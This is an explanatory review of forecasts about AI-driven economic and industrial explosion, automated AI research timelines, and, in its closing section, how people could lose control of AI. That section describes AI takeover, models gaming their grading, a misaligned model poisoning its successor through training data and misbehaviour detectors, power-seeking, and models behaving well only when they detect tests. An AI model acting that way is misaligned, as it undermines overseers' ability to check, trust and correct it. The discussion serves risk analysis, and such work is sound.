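The comparison with rats shows that a complicated object can copy itself quickly, but a rat's task is easier than an industrial economy's. A rat eats food that plants have already made, doesn't have to grow grain, smelt metal or build a barn, and produces only more rats. The speed of rats is therefore not evidence that factories could reproduce as fast. It isn't a strict upper limit either, because no law of physics prevents a machine from reproducing faster than an animal.

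Forethought supports the bound by extending the experience curves. It estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times the number built so far, if each used 100 watts, as a person does. Extending the curves to that number reduces the doubling time from a year to a few days under cautious assumptions, a few hours under moderate ones and less than a second under aggressive ones. The last result is mainly evidence that the curves cannot continue that far.

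Even the middle estimate is too fast, because robots start from almost nothing, while the rest of industry is already large and has less room to grow. Forethought acknowledges that it left out other kinds of capital. Suppose steel, machinery and power can double only about eight times before they reach the limit on energy. If growth speeds up after every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to about two months by then.

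Energy is also a more physical test of the upper bound. As a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out, a solar-powered factory can't reproduce until its panels have collected enough energy to make the panels for the next one. Today's silicon panels take about a year. In the fourth part, Binder therefore designs a solar grid to reproduce as fast as possible. Its panels are thin plastic sheets that machines roll out over the ground, with two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a material that manufacturers don't yet use at scale. The panels, cables and batteries need to last only a year.

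With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, this system would take about ten days to produce as much energy as was used to make it. Doubling would take at least 16 days, because the factories that make the parts also take energy and time to build. The minimum doubling time across his designs ranges from nine days to about a month. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says its authors could think of no other public example of someone designing future technology on the assumption that AI and robot workers are abundant.

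The design makes a doubling time of weeks more credible than the comparison with rats does, but only for energy. Some of its components are unproven. One battery catalyst has to last a year, but researchers have so far shown it working for only hundreds of hours. Even the quickest of these grids would grow slightly too slowly to match the weekly doublings that Davidson and MacAskill discuss, although Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days if very small machines used the power where they collected it. Robots, vehicles and chips need much longer supply chains than solar panels, and Binder thinks they could plausibly limit growth to a slower rate.

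## Would the wider economy change as fast?

An economy can double every year or two only if machines do nearly all the work of industry. Many economists expect some of that work to need people for decades, and in their models this limits how fast the economy can grow. If they are right, AI could transform software, mathematics and its own development while the whole economy grew only a little faster than before.

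### Weak links

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electric light, aircraft, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them changed the long-run rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. Productivity is limited by the steps people still have to do themselves, such as choosing which matrix a computer should invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly.

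Jones calls such remaining human tasks weak links. The idea goes back to the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because of a brittle rubber seal, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published his essay. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later applied the idea to AI. In their model, growth can stay limited even when machines do nearly everything, but it can explode if machines take over the production of both goods and ideas. In 2025 Benjamin Jones suggested that bottlenecks could limit the effect on growth even when AI automates research.

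A small example shows how a weak link works. Suppose an economy depends on two equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task done, output is

$$Y = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{X_1} + \frac{1}{X_2}}$$

With one worker on each task, output is 1. If AI does an unlimited amount of the first task, 1/X₁ falls to zero and output rises to 2. It stays there however good the AI becomes, because the second worker gets no more done than before.

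Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become unlimited and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution, which they set at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. They put all the work that someone could do remotely on a computer at about a third of the economy, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output by only 19%.

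These results are very sensitive to σ. At 0.75, unlimited remote work would more than triple output. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for a slightly different elasticity, the one between capital and labour in the United States. Even a σ of 0.45 would double the 19% gain. Davidson and colleagues found that modest automation could make growth explosive when they assumed an elasticity of 1, at which no task limits output in this way.

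### Where the freed workers go

In the two-task example, the first worker is left with nothing to do. If that worker can help with the second task, X₂ rises to 2 and output rises to 4 instead of 2.

Binder relies on this in his reply to the economists. If people still have to do one task in 20, those who used to do the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow about twentyfold before it needs more workers. He expects that somebody will probably have worked out how to automate the last task by then. His figure is cautious because it assumes the tasks must be done in fixed proportions. The gain is larger if abundant machine work can make up for some of the missing human work. The table shows how many times larger output becomes when machines do unlimited amounts of the automated tasks.

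| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 20 | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

The figures that assume workers stay in their current jobs apply to the first years after a sudden advance. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A programmer can't move into these jobs within a month, and some require a licence. Automating software alone would also free too few people to make much difference elsewhere. Binder's reply applies to a longer period, in which AI has freed a large part of the workforce and the remaining jobs are ones most people can learn.

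Machine work would be limited, so the largest numbers in the table are out of reach at first. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times the work people used to do on each task, output can grow at most tenfold, even with full automation. The number of chips and robots would therefore also limit growth.

The growth rate depends as much on how long the gain takes as on its size. A twentyfold gain in output means growth of about 16% a year if it takes two decades, but only 3% a year if it takes a century. Once everyone has moved to the last task that hasn't been automated, output can grow only as fast as people get better at that task. Jones and Tonetti assume they improve by 0.5% a year.

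### How quickly the remaining tasks would have to go

If machines take over a constant fraction of people's remaining tasks each year, output grows at a steady rate. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), explains that each time the share of tasks left to people halves, twice as many people can work on each remaining task.

Jones and Tonetti start one simulation of the future with machines taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, a rate based on the history of American business. With σ at 0.3 and workers free to move, growth is about 2.5% a year. Machines would have to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the starting rate, for growth to reach the 30% a year that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive.

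In that simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at the old pace. A second simulation assumes machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and take over about 4% of the remaining tasks a year at first. Growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040, and mathematically becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

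Even the slow version implies growth of 19% a year in the very long run, if the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. If people permanently keep 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls back. The two paths look the same for the first 75 years, so nobody could tell from a long record of steady growth whether the last tasks will be automated.

The historical figures are also uncertain. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, a method they call "heroic". By their main estimate, machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

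Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing about the model is particularly "AI". In the model, new ideas improve every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. It also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers could grow through investment. The point about bottlenecks matters because a task becomes more valuable to automate as it becomes the last thing limiting output. But better research would not remove a bottleneck that exists because of the law or because customers want a person. Coey also admits that suggesting such additions is much easier than building a model with them.

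Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to happen sooner. The fastest scenario it describes from Jones's work has growth of 13% in 2040, while the blog's own forecast is at least 30%. The disagreement is largely about how soon AI will take over each kind of work.

### Fast progress in only some kinds of work

AI could also become extremely good at research on itself without becoming much better at most jobs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve AI's own algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise output in the wider economy, and the software loop requires only the narrow ones.

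Broad capabilities will speed up too only if better algorithms keep helping with ordinary work. Suppose each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency brings 1.2% more new improvements. The algorithms then improve faster and faster, as they would with any figure above 1%. Now suppose each 1% gain also weakens the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The net figure for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so progress in ordinary work slows down while the algorithms continue to accelerate.

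This could happen if ordinary work needs data that AI companies don't have. For example, nobody has an automatic test of whether a manager handled a difficult employee well. Trammell and Korinek suggest that further large advances may require records of what people learn on the job. Even a huge number of genius-level AIs would then eventually have to wait for the economy to produce more information, so progress would depend on economic activity as well as computing power.

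Cunningham and colleagues expect such lopsided progress to solve old puzzles in mathematics and perhaps produce new materials through computational chemistry, but to achieve much less in messier fields. Mathematics in 2026 fits this description well, but this is weaker evidence about the future because AI's abilities could still broaden.

### Adoption, regulation and human services

Companies may take a long time to use even very capable AI. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to unfold over decades. They argue that an advance in AI changes the economy only after somebody has turned it into useful products and organisations have changed how they work.

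Electricity is the usual precedent. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the move to factories built around electric power "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using AI by late 2024, and that it was adopted faster at first than personal computers or the internet. In experiments with writing, customer support, programming and legal work, AI cut the time a task took by between 15% and more than 50%. But a hospital or an insurer may need years to reorganise around a chatbot that one person can start using in minutes.

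Binder replies that AI able to do a whole job would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like a new machine. He adds that a few years' delay matters little when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The comparison with workers is convincing for AI that can take over a complete job, since companies already know how to hire people and give them work, but less so for AI that can do four-fifths of a job, because companies would have to redesign the job.

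Laws could slow the change too. A rule that a doctor must approve every diagnosis, for example, creates a weak link even if AI makes better diagnoses. Binder doubts that such rules could stop an industrial explosion, because factories would move to places that allowed them and those places would become much richer. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They cite England, which tried between the 1780s and the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving, but smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints.

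The English example shows that it is hard to keep a technology from foreigners, but it doesn't show that restricting its use at home is as hard. Competition between countries should also affect factories more than courts, schools and hospitals, which mostly serve people nearby. Local opposition has already had some effect on AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

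Some customers will want a person even when a machine could do the work. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's examples, which include childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. They also point out that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, long after engines replaced them for most purposes. As goods became cheaper, human services would become relatively expensive and could take a growing share of spending. Binder accepts this but argues it would not stop factories from multiplying, because an industrial economy doesn't need babysitters or singers to build more machines.

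People would also keep part of the economy's income if robots could never do certain essential physical tasks. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, shows this in a model with an elasticity of 1 between mental and physical work. If the two count equally and the computing power for mental work grows by 20% a year, output grows by about 10% a year, so the need for human work halves growth but doesn't stop it. In Bara's numerical example, robots take over physical work after 92 years, but he seems to have used an estimate of the world's computing power per second as if it were per year. Correcting that alone would reduce the 92 years to about six.

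### From almost no effect to explosive growth

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest prominent forecasts, estimating in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be less than 1% higher on Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% higher on theirs. Binder objects that the low figure essentially assumes ten more years of AI with the abilities of 2023.

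In models that allow full automation, by contrast, Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, because machines that could replace people throughout production could also build more machines. Scarce land and minerals would slow this growth but probably not prevent it. Less than 5% of income goes to owners of natural resources, and even if the supply of these resources were fixed, full automation could raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

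Automating research alone would do much less in their main example. The difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much faster in the economy as a whole than in AI software. If the population grows by 1% a year and people are still needed for production, automating research raises long-run technology growth only from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year. There could still be a large temporary burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI were as capable and efficient as a human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

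Epoch AI's GATE model includes the effect of AI on its own development. Trammell and Korinek say that GATE and the *AI 2027* scenario both predict near-complete automation of research within several years and rapid economic growth afterwards, but that such models contain speculative elements. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation and then explosive growth by the end of the century.

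Much of the gap between these forecasts comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu considers a limited set of tasks, while in GATE AI can take over every task. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth when machines can do everything, so the models' results mostly agree on that point.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will progress. One possible reason is that highly capable AI could still leave some work to people. Two economists who expect the same AI could disagree about how much it would matter if people still had to do one task in 20, or about how long companies and governments would take to adapt. Better evidence about AI's abilities would therefore settle only part of the dispute.

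### Growth so far, and what GDP leaves out

The economic data show little sign of a transformation so far. Trammell and Korinek found in 2025 that growth was not speeding up, and that any rise in the share of income going to owners of capital was modest and easy to explain in other ways. They also cite Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that language models had brought only modest productivity gains. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys.

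Using AI often makes little difference to a company's results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

These figures are good evidence against large effects today, but weaker evidence about later years. Trammell and Korinek note that an explosion beginning with automated research might give almost no warning in economic statistics. One that depended on robots should be easier to see coming, because companies would first have to invest heavily in making them. They report little evidence of such investment in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, though their review dates from September 2025.

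GDP per person could also understate a transformation. Statisticians weight the growth of each product by its share of spending. When a product becomes very cheap, its share often falls, even if people use far more of it. If factories doubled their output of goods that made up 5% of spending both before and after, measured GDP would rise by just under 4% that year. Industry could therefore double every year, as Binder calculates, while GDP grew much more slowly. He counts physical output instead of GDP for this reason.

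GDP also misses benefits that people don't pay for. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots were worth much more to their users than they earned for the companies that make them. Conversable Economist suggests that better health from AI-based research could matter more to people than its effect on growth. Conversely, factories that only build more factories raise GDP per person without making anyone's life better.

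AI could be dangerous even if growth stayed slow. Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner, because most links have to improve before growth accelerates, while damaging just one can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it had much effect on GDP.

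## How soon could AI do most human work?

Forecasters who disagree about when AI will do most human work often mean different events. Three milestones are worth distinguishing because they could be years apart.

The first is AI that can replace the best AI researchers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines this as the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Reaching it requires better software and the chips that companies are already buying. After that, the software loop could run without people.

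The second is AI that can do nearly all the work people do at a computer. A fast software loop could produce this within months, but only if progress in AI research carries over to fields such as law and management. Doing this work on a large scale would also take many more chips, so it depends partly on the two hardware loops.

The third milestone is machines that can do most physical work. Software could design and control the robots, but building them depends on factories and the chip-production loop.

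Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly distinguishes between self-improvement, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and the transformation of the world. He notes that each prediction covers both where AI is heading and how fast. Someone can therefore expect all three and still reject the dates that follow.

### The case for 2027

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at almost all tasks before 2028. By this they mean AI that could automate all office work, so neither forecast covers manual work.

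METR's report was the *AI 2027* group's most important evidence. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the change behind METR's estimate was a rise from about 15 points a year to about 29 on Anthropic's benchmark index. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, then AI is multiplying the pace by about 1.7. The group's scenario reached that level five months later than this.

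Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of the first milestone in several ways.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the productivity gain from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
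| Simulate the feedback, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late. But the staff estimates are probably too high, which would make the second date too early. The five results also support each other less than they seem to, because most rely on evidence from one company.

The simulation deserves the least weight. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues could not work out what was wrong with the model. The February date comes from the same model. In its typical run, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher in September 2026. That seems generous given how Claude Fable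 5 did at choosing between research proposals, although newer models may do better. The February date also moves later if the runs have to match an estimated speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, but they think these are very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

### Other recent forecasts

Chan and colleagues get a slightly later date from METR's time horizons. If these keep doubling about every three months, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take people several months. They call this extrapolation tentative.

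The result depends on how long the recent trend lasts. If the time horizon were 27 hours in November 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 1,050 hours by June 2028, or roughly six months of full-time work. If the doubling time went back to seven months, it would reach about 180 hours, or about one month of full-time work.

OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company may set an ambitious one to attract staff and investors. But OpenAI knows more than outsiders about its unreleased models.

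The independent forecasting group Sentinel has also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, and that many of them should have changed their minds months earlier.

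### How "AI 2027" has held up

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates, by which they thought there was a 50% chance of this happening, were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

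Several predictions held up well. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. AI agents for everyday errands struggled to find users, as predicted, while coding agents began to change programmers' work. But the best score on a version of SWE-bench in mid-2025 was 74.5%, not the predicted 85%, and OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than predicted.

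AI was also speeding up software research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025. Of the scenario's predictions, this one matters most for the software loop. If METR is right, the speedup went from behind the scenario's schedule to five months ahead of it within a year.

The group has moved its dates a long way, both later and earlier. Its December 2025 update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), introduced a better model, whose dates were roughly three to five years later than those of the model behind the scenario. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was late 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April Kokotajlo had moved his to mid-2028 and Lifland had made a similar change.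 In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best researchers before 2029. Three months later, he and his co-authors all thought 2027 likely.

These changes show that the group responds to evidence, but also that its estimates are unstable. Its forecast moved by more than a year after one report and could move back after another, for example if other companies' data showed much less acceleration.

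### Who underestimated AI

Most other forecasters did worse than *AI 2027* because they expected slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of predictions. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematics problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this by December 2027.

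Forecasts of time horizons were also too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) estimated the length of tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time at the end of 2026. Each group's median estimate was between three and three and a half hours. AI reached three hours in April.

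Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic. Todd finds that advances they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Anthropic, for example, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

Forecasters may also have underestimated how soon AI would speed up its own development. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters gave only about a one in five chance of progress becoming three times as fast, even supposing that AI was already better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons Now 10x Year* suggested that AI companies might double their pace of research once time horizons reached about six months. METR estimates that Anthropic has already roughly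 doubled its pace, although the best public models have time horizons of 27 hours. Anthropic's internal models are stronger, but probably not by enough to explain the gap between 27 hours and six months.

However, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The surprises came mainly in mathematics, coding and other tasks with checkable answers. This record is a good reason to take early dates for automated AI research seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI will do most office work, and almost no evidence about robots.

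### The case for longer timelines

*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most detailed reply to the new forecasts. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but has since become more doubtful about what caused the acceleration.

One of his reasons is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. If this happened at Anthropic, the acceleration may be harder to sustain, because it will last only while the company keeps adding chips unusually quickly.

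He also thinks that Anthropic's staff greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Tadepalli had explained METR's result by assuming that AI makes each researcher seven times as fast. He now calculates that, if this were true, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

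The comparison with GPT-5.2 leaves out whatever help that model already gave. But OpenAI released it in December 2025, soon after the acceleration at Anthropic began, so this omission explains only part of the gap between 1.3 and 7. Differences between the two companies may also contribute. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be larger than the OpenAI survey implies, though not by much.

Google DeepMind's recent progress also supports Tadepalli's view. Its public models have caught up considerably in six months, although outsiders believed its internal models were weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If better internal AI already gave a company a decisive advantage, OpenAI and Anthropic should have pulled further ahead. Tadepalli accepts that there is probably still a gap between the companies' internal models.

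His most important objection is about the step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. METR's report is evidence only about automated AI research. People with long timelines often expect the next step to take much longer, because AI would need data from other kinds of work. Mowshowitz instead expects that AI able to take over AI research would quickly build AI able to do everything else. In February, Kokotajlo expected about one year between fully automated coding and superintelligence, and Lifland about two. The 35–65% forecast leaves much less time. If AI replaced the best researchers in mid-2027, it would have to master nearly all other office work within about six months.

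### Do time horizons carry over to messy work?

Much of this disagreement is about whether results on well-defined tasks predict performance on messy ones. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* raised this problem when time horizons were still under an hour, noting that METR's tests left out kinds of work that models struggled with. Models have improved greatly since then, but the main tests still favour tasks that a computer can mark.

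A good test of messy work would follow an AI through several months of an ordinary job, with changing instructions, office politics and results that take a long time to appear. Few such tests exist, partly because they are slow and expensive. The model being tested would also be out of date by the time the test finished.

Time horizons are hard to interpret even for programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without its human programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate the gain in programmers' speed from using AI. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. Doubling the gain to 1 makes them twice as fast, and doubling it again makes them three times as fast. This method tracks progress towards replacing programmers more directly,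 but it relies on estimates of the gain, which Tadepalli disputes.

80,000 Hours describes two camps that disagree about how fast the change will come. People in the faster camp often come from mathematics, philosophy, physics or computer science. They emphasise the software loop and expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. The slower camp, made up largely of economists, expects chips and robots to matter most and the change to build over 5 to 20 years. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, in which growth is still only 2.5% a year in 2075, is more conservative than either camp. The two camps could agree on when AI will take over AI research and still disagree by more than a decade about when machines will do most physical work.

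### An illustration: from automated research to 25 million robots

The table below combines fast and slow assumptions about software with fast and slow assumptions about robots. It is an illustration, not a forecast. All dates except mid-2027 refer to the start of the year.

| Stage | Fast software, fast robots | Fast software, slow robots | Slow software, fast robots | Slow software, slow robots |
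|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace the best AI researchers | mid-2027 | mid-2027 | 2031 | 2031 |
| AI can do nearly all work at a computer | 2028 | 2028 | 2036 | 2036 |
| 100,000 robots that can do most manual jobs | 2029 | 2033 | 2037 | 2041 |
| About 25 million such robots | 2033 | 2049 | 2041 | 2057 |

AI masters the rest of office work six months after AI research with fast software, and five years after with slow software. The first 100,000 capable robots arrive one year later in the fast case and five years later in the slow one. Growing to about 25 million robots takes eight doublings, at six months each in the fast case and two years each in the slow one.

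At first, robots and factories would take much longer than six months to multiply by themselves, but existing factories could help. Car plants make about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours estimates that converted plants might make between 100 million and one billion human-sized robots a year. By the end of the fast case, robot makers would need to produce about 25 million a year, a quarter of the lowest estimate. They would also need enough motors, batteries and chips, which car plants could not supply.

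Automation could take longer than in the slow case. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, and at that rate eight doublings would take 48. Robots might also remain unable to do many manual jobs, no matter how good AI became at office work.

The final date depends more on the assumptions about robots than on those about software. Switching from the fast to the slow software assumptions delays the 25 million robots by eight years, while making the same switch for the robot assumptions delays them by sixteen. If AI research were automated a year later, everything else would happen a year later, but adding a year to the robots' doubling time would delay the final date by eight years.

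Even 25 million robots would not do most of the world's physical work. Forethought assumes each robot would work three times as many hours as a person and do twice as much per hour, so 25 million would do the work of about 150 million people. That is close to the number of Americans with jobs, but only a small share of the world's workers. In every column, AI can do nearly all computer work at least five years before there are 25 million robots.

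## How could people lose control?

If AI masters office work years before capable robots are common, AI systems could for a time outperform people at research, hacking and persuasion but still need people to run power stations and repair chip factories. One of the main disagreements about control is whether that need would protect anyone.

People lose control of AI when they can no longer correct or stop it. One form of this is a takeover, in which AI systems seize power. Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that in a takeover the AI systems would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

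### Less time to check, and fewer people who can

A faster software loop would leave people less time to understand each new system. Suppose a company needs two months to test a model properly. If automated research makes progress ten times as fast as today, the best systems would advance as much in those two months as they now would in 20 months. The company would have to either fall far behind its rivals or deploy models before it has finished testing them. Ord adds that if the jumps between models were bigger, society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI before much more powerful AI arrives.

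Some defences also speed up less than the threats. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly software, so they are more likely to keep pace.

Automation also leaves fewer people able to notice a problem, because staff who no longer do the work gradually lose the knowledge to judge it. AI companies plan to fill this gap with more AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra points out that the safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely increasingly on AI as it improves. Checking everything the AI does slows research down, but if people stop checking before it deserves their trust, they may give it the power to take over. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight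 by AI an unsolved problem and note that recent models have become harder to oversee.

An AI system that does research also shapes later systems. It may write practice problems for the next model, mark the answers and maintain the software that detects misbehaviour. If its aims are wrong, it could use any of these jobs to give the next model the same aims, which Chan and colleagues call "poisoning" the successor. Ord warns that a single AI could corrupt all later ones this way. People can retrain one faulty model, but in this case the AI systems helping them look for the fault would have it too.

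A company could use an older model it trusts to check the newer one, but faster progress widens the gap in ability between them. Anthropic's Claude agents found a method for supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, though it did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

### Aims that nobody intended

None of this would lead to a takeover if AI systems reliably pursued the aims their developers intended. The argument also depends on the assumption that some systems will pursue other aims persistently enough to resist correction.

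A model's aims come from training, not from an engineer writing them in. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned high scores, but a score only approximates what the developer wants. If training rewards programs that pass a set of tests, a model may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to pass the tests without doing so. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports Christiano's worry that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

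An AI with an unintended aim could be dangerous without being hostile to people. Extra computing power and freedom from interruption help with almost any long task, so a system might seek them even if its aim were harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes this mechanism but notes that it depends on the system and its constraints, so not every capable AI would necessarily seek power or resist shutdown.

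Experiments show that training can change a model's character in ways nobody planned. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen* quotes the researcher Owain Evans on "emergent misalignment". In the best-known example, his group trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is good evidence that developers don't fully understand what training teaches, but weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the researchers deliberately used bad training data.

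On the other hand, today's models mostly do what people ask; companies could not otherwise leave most of their coding to them. But people can check most of the work that models do now, so this record may not show how models will behave when people can't. A model trying to deceive its developers would also behave well while it expected them to check, so good behaviour in tests becomes less reassuring as models get better at recognising tests.

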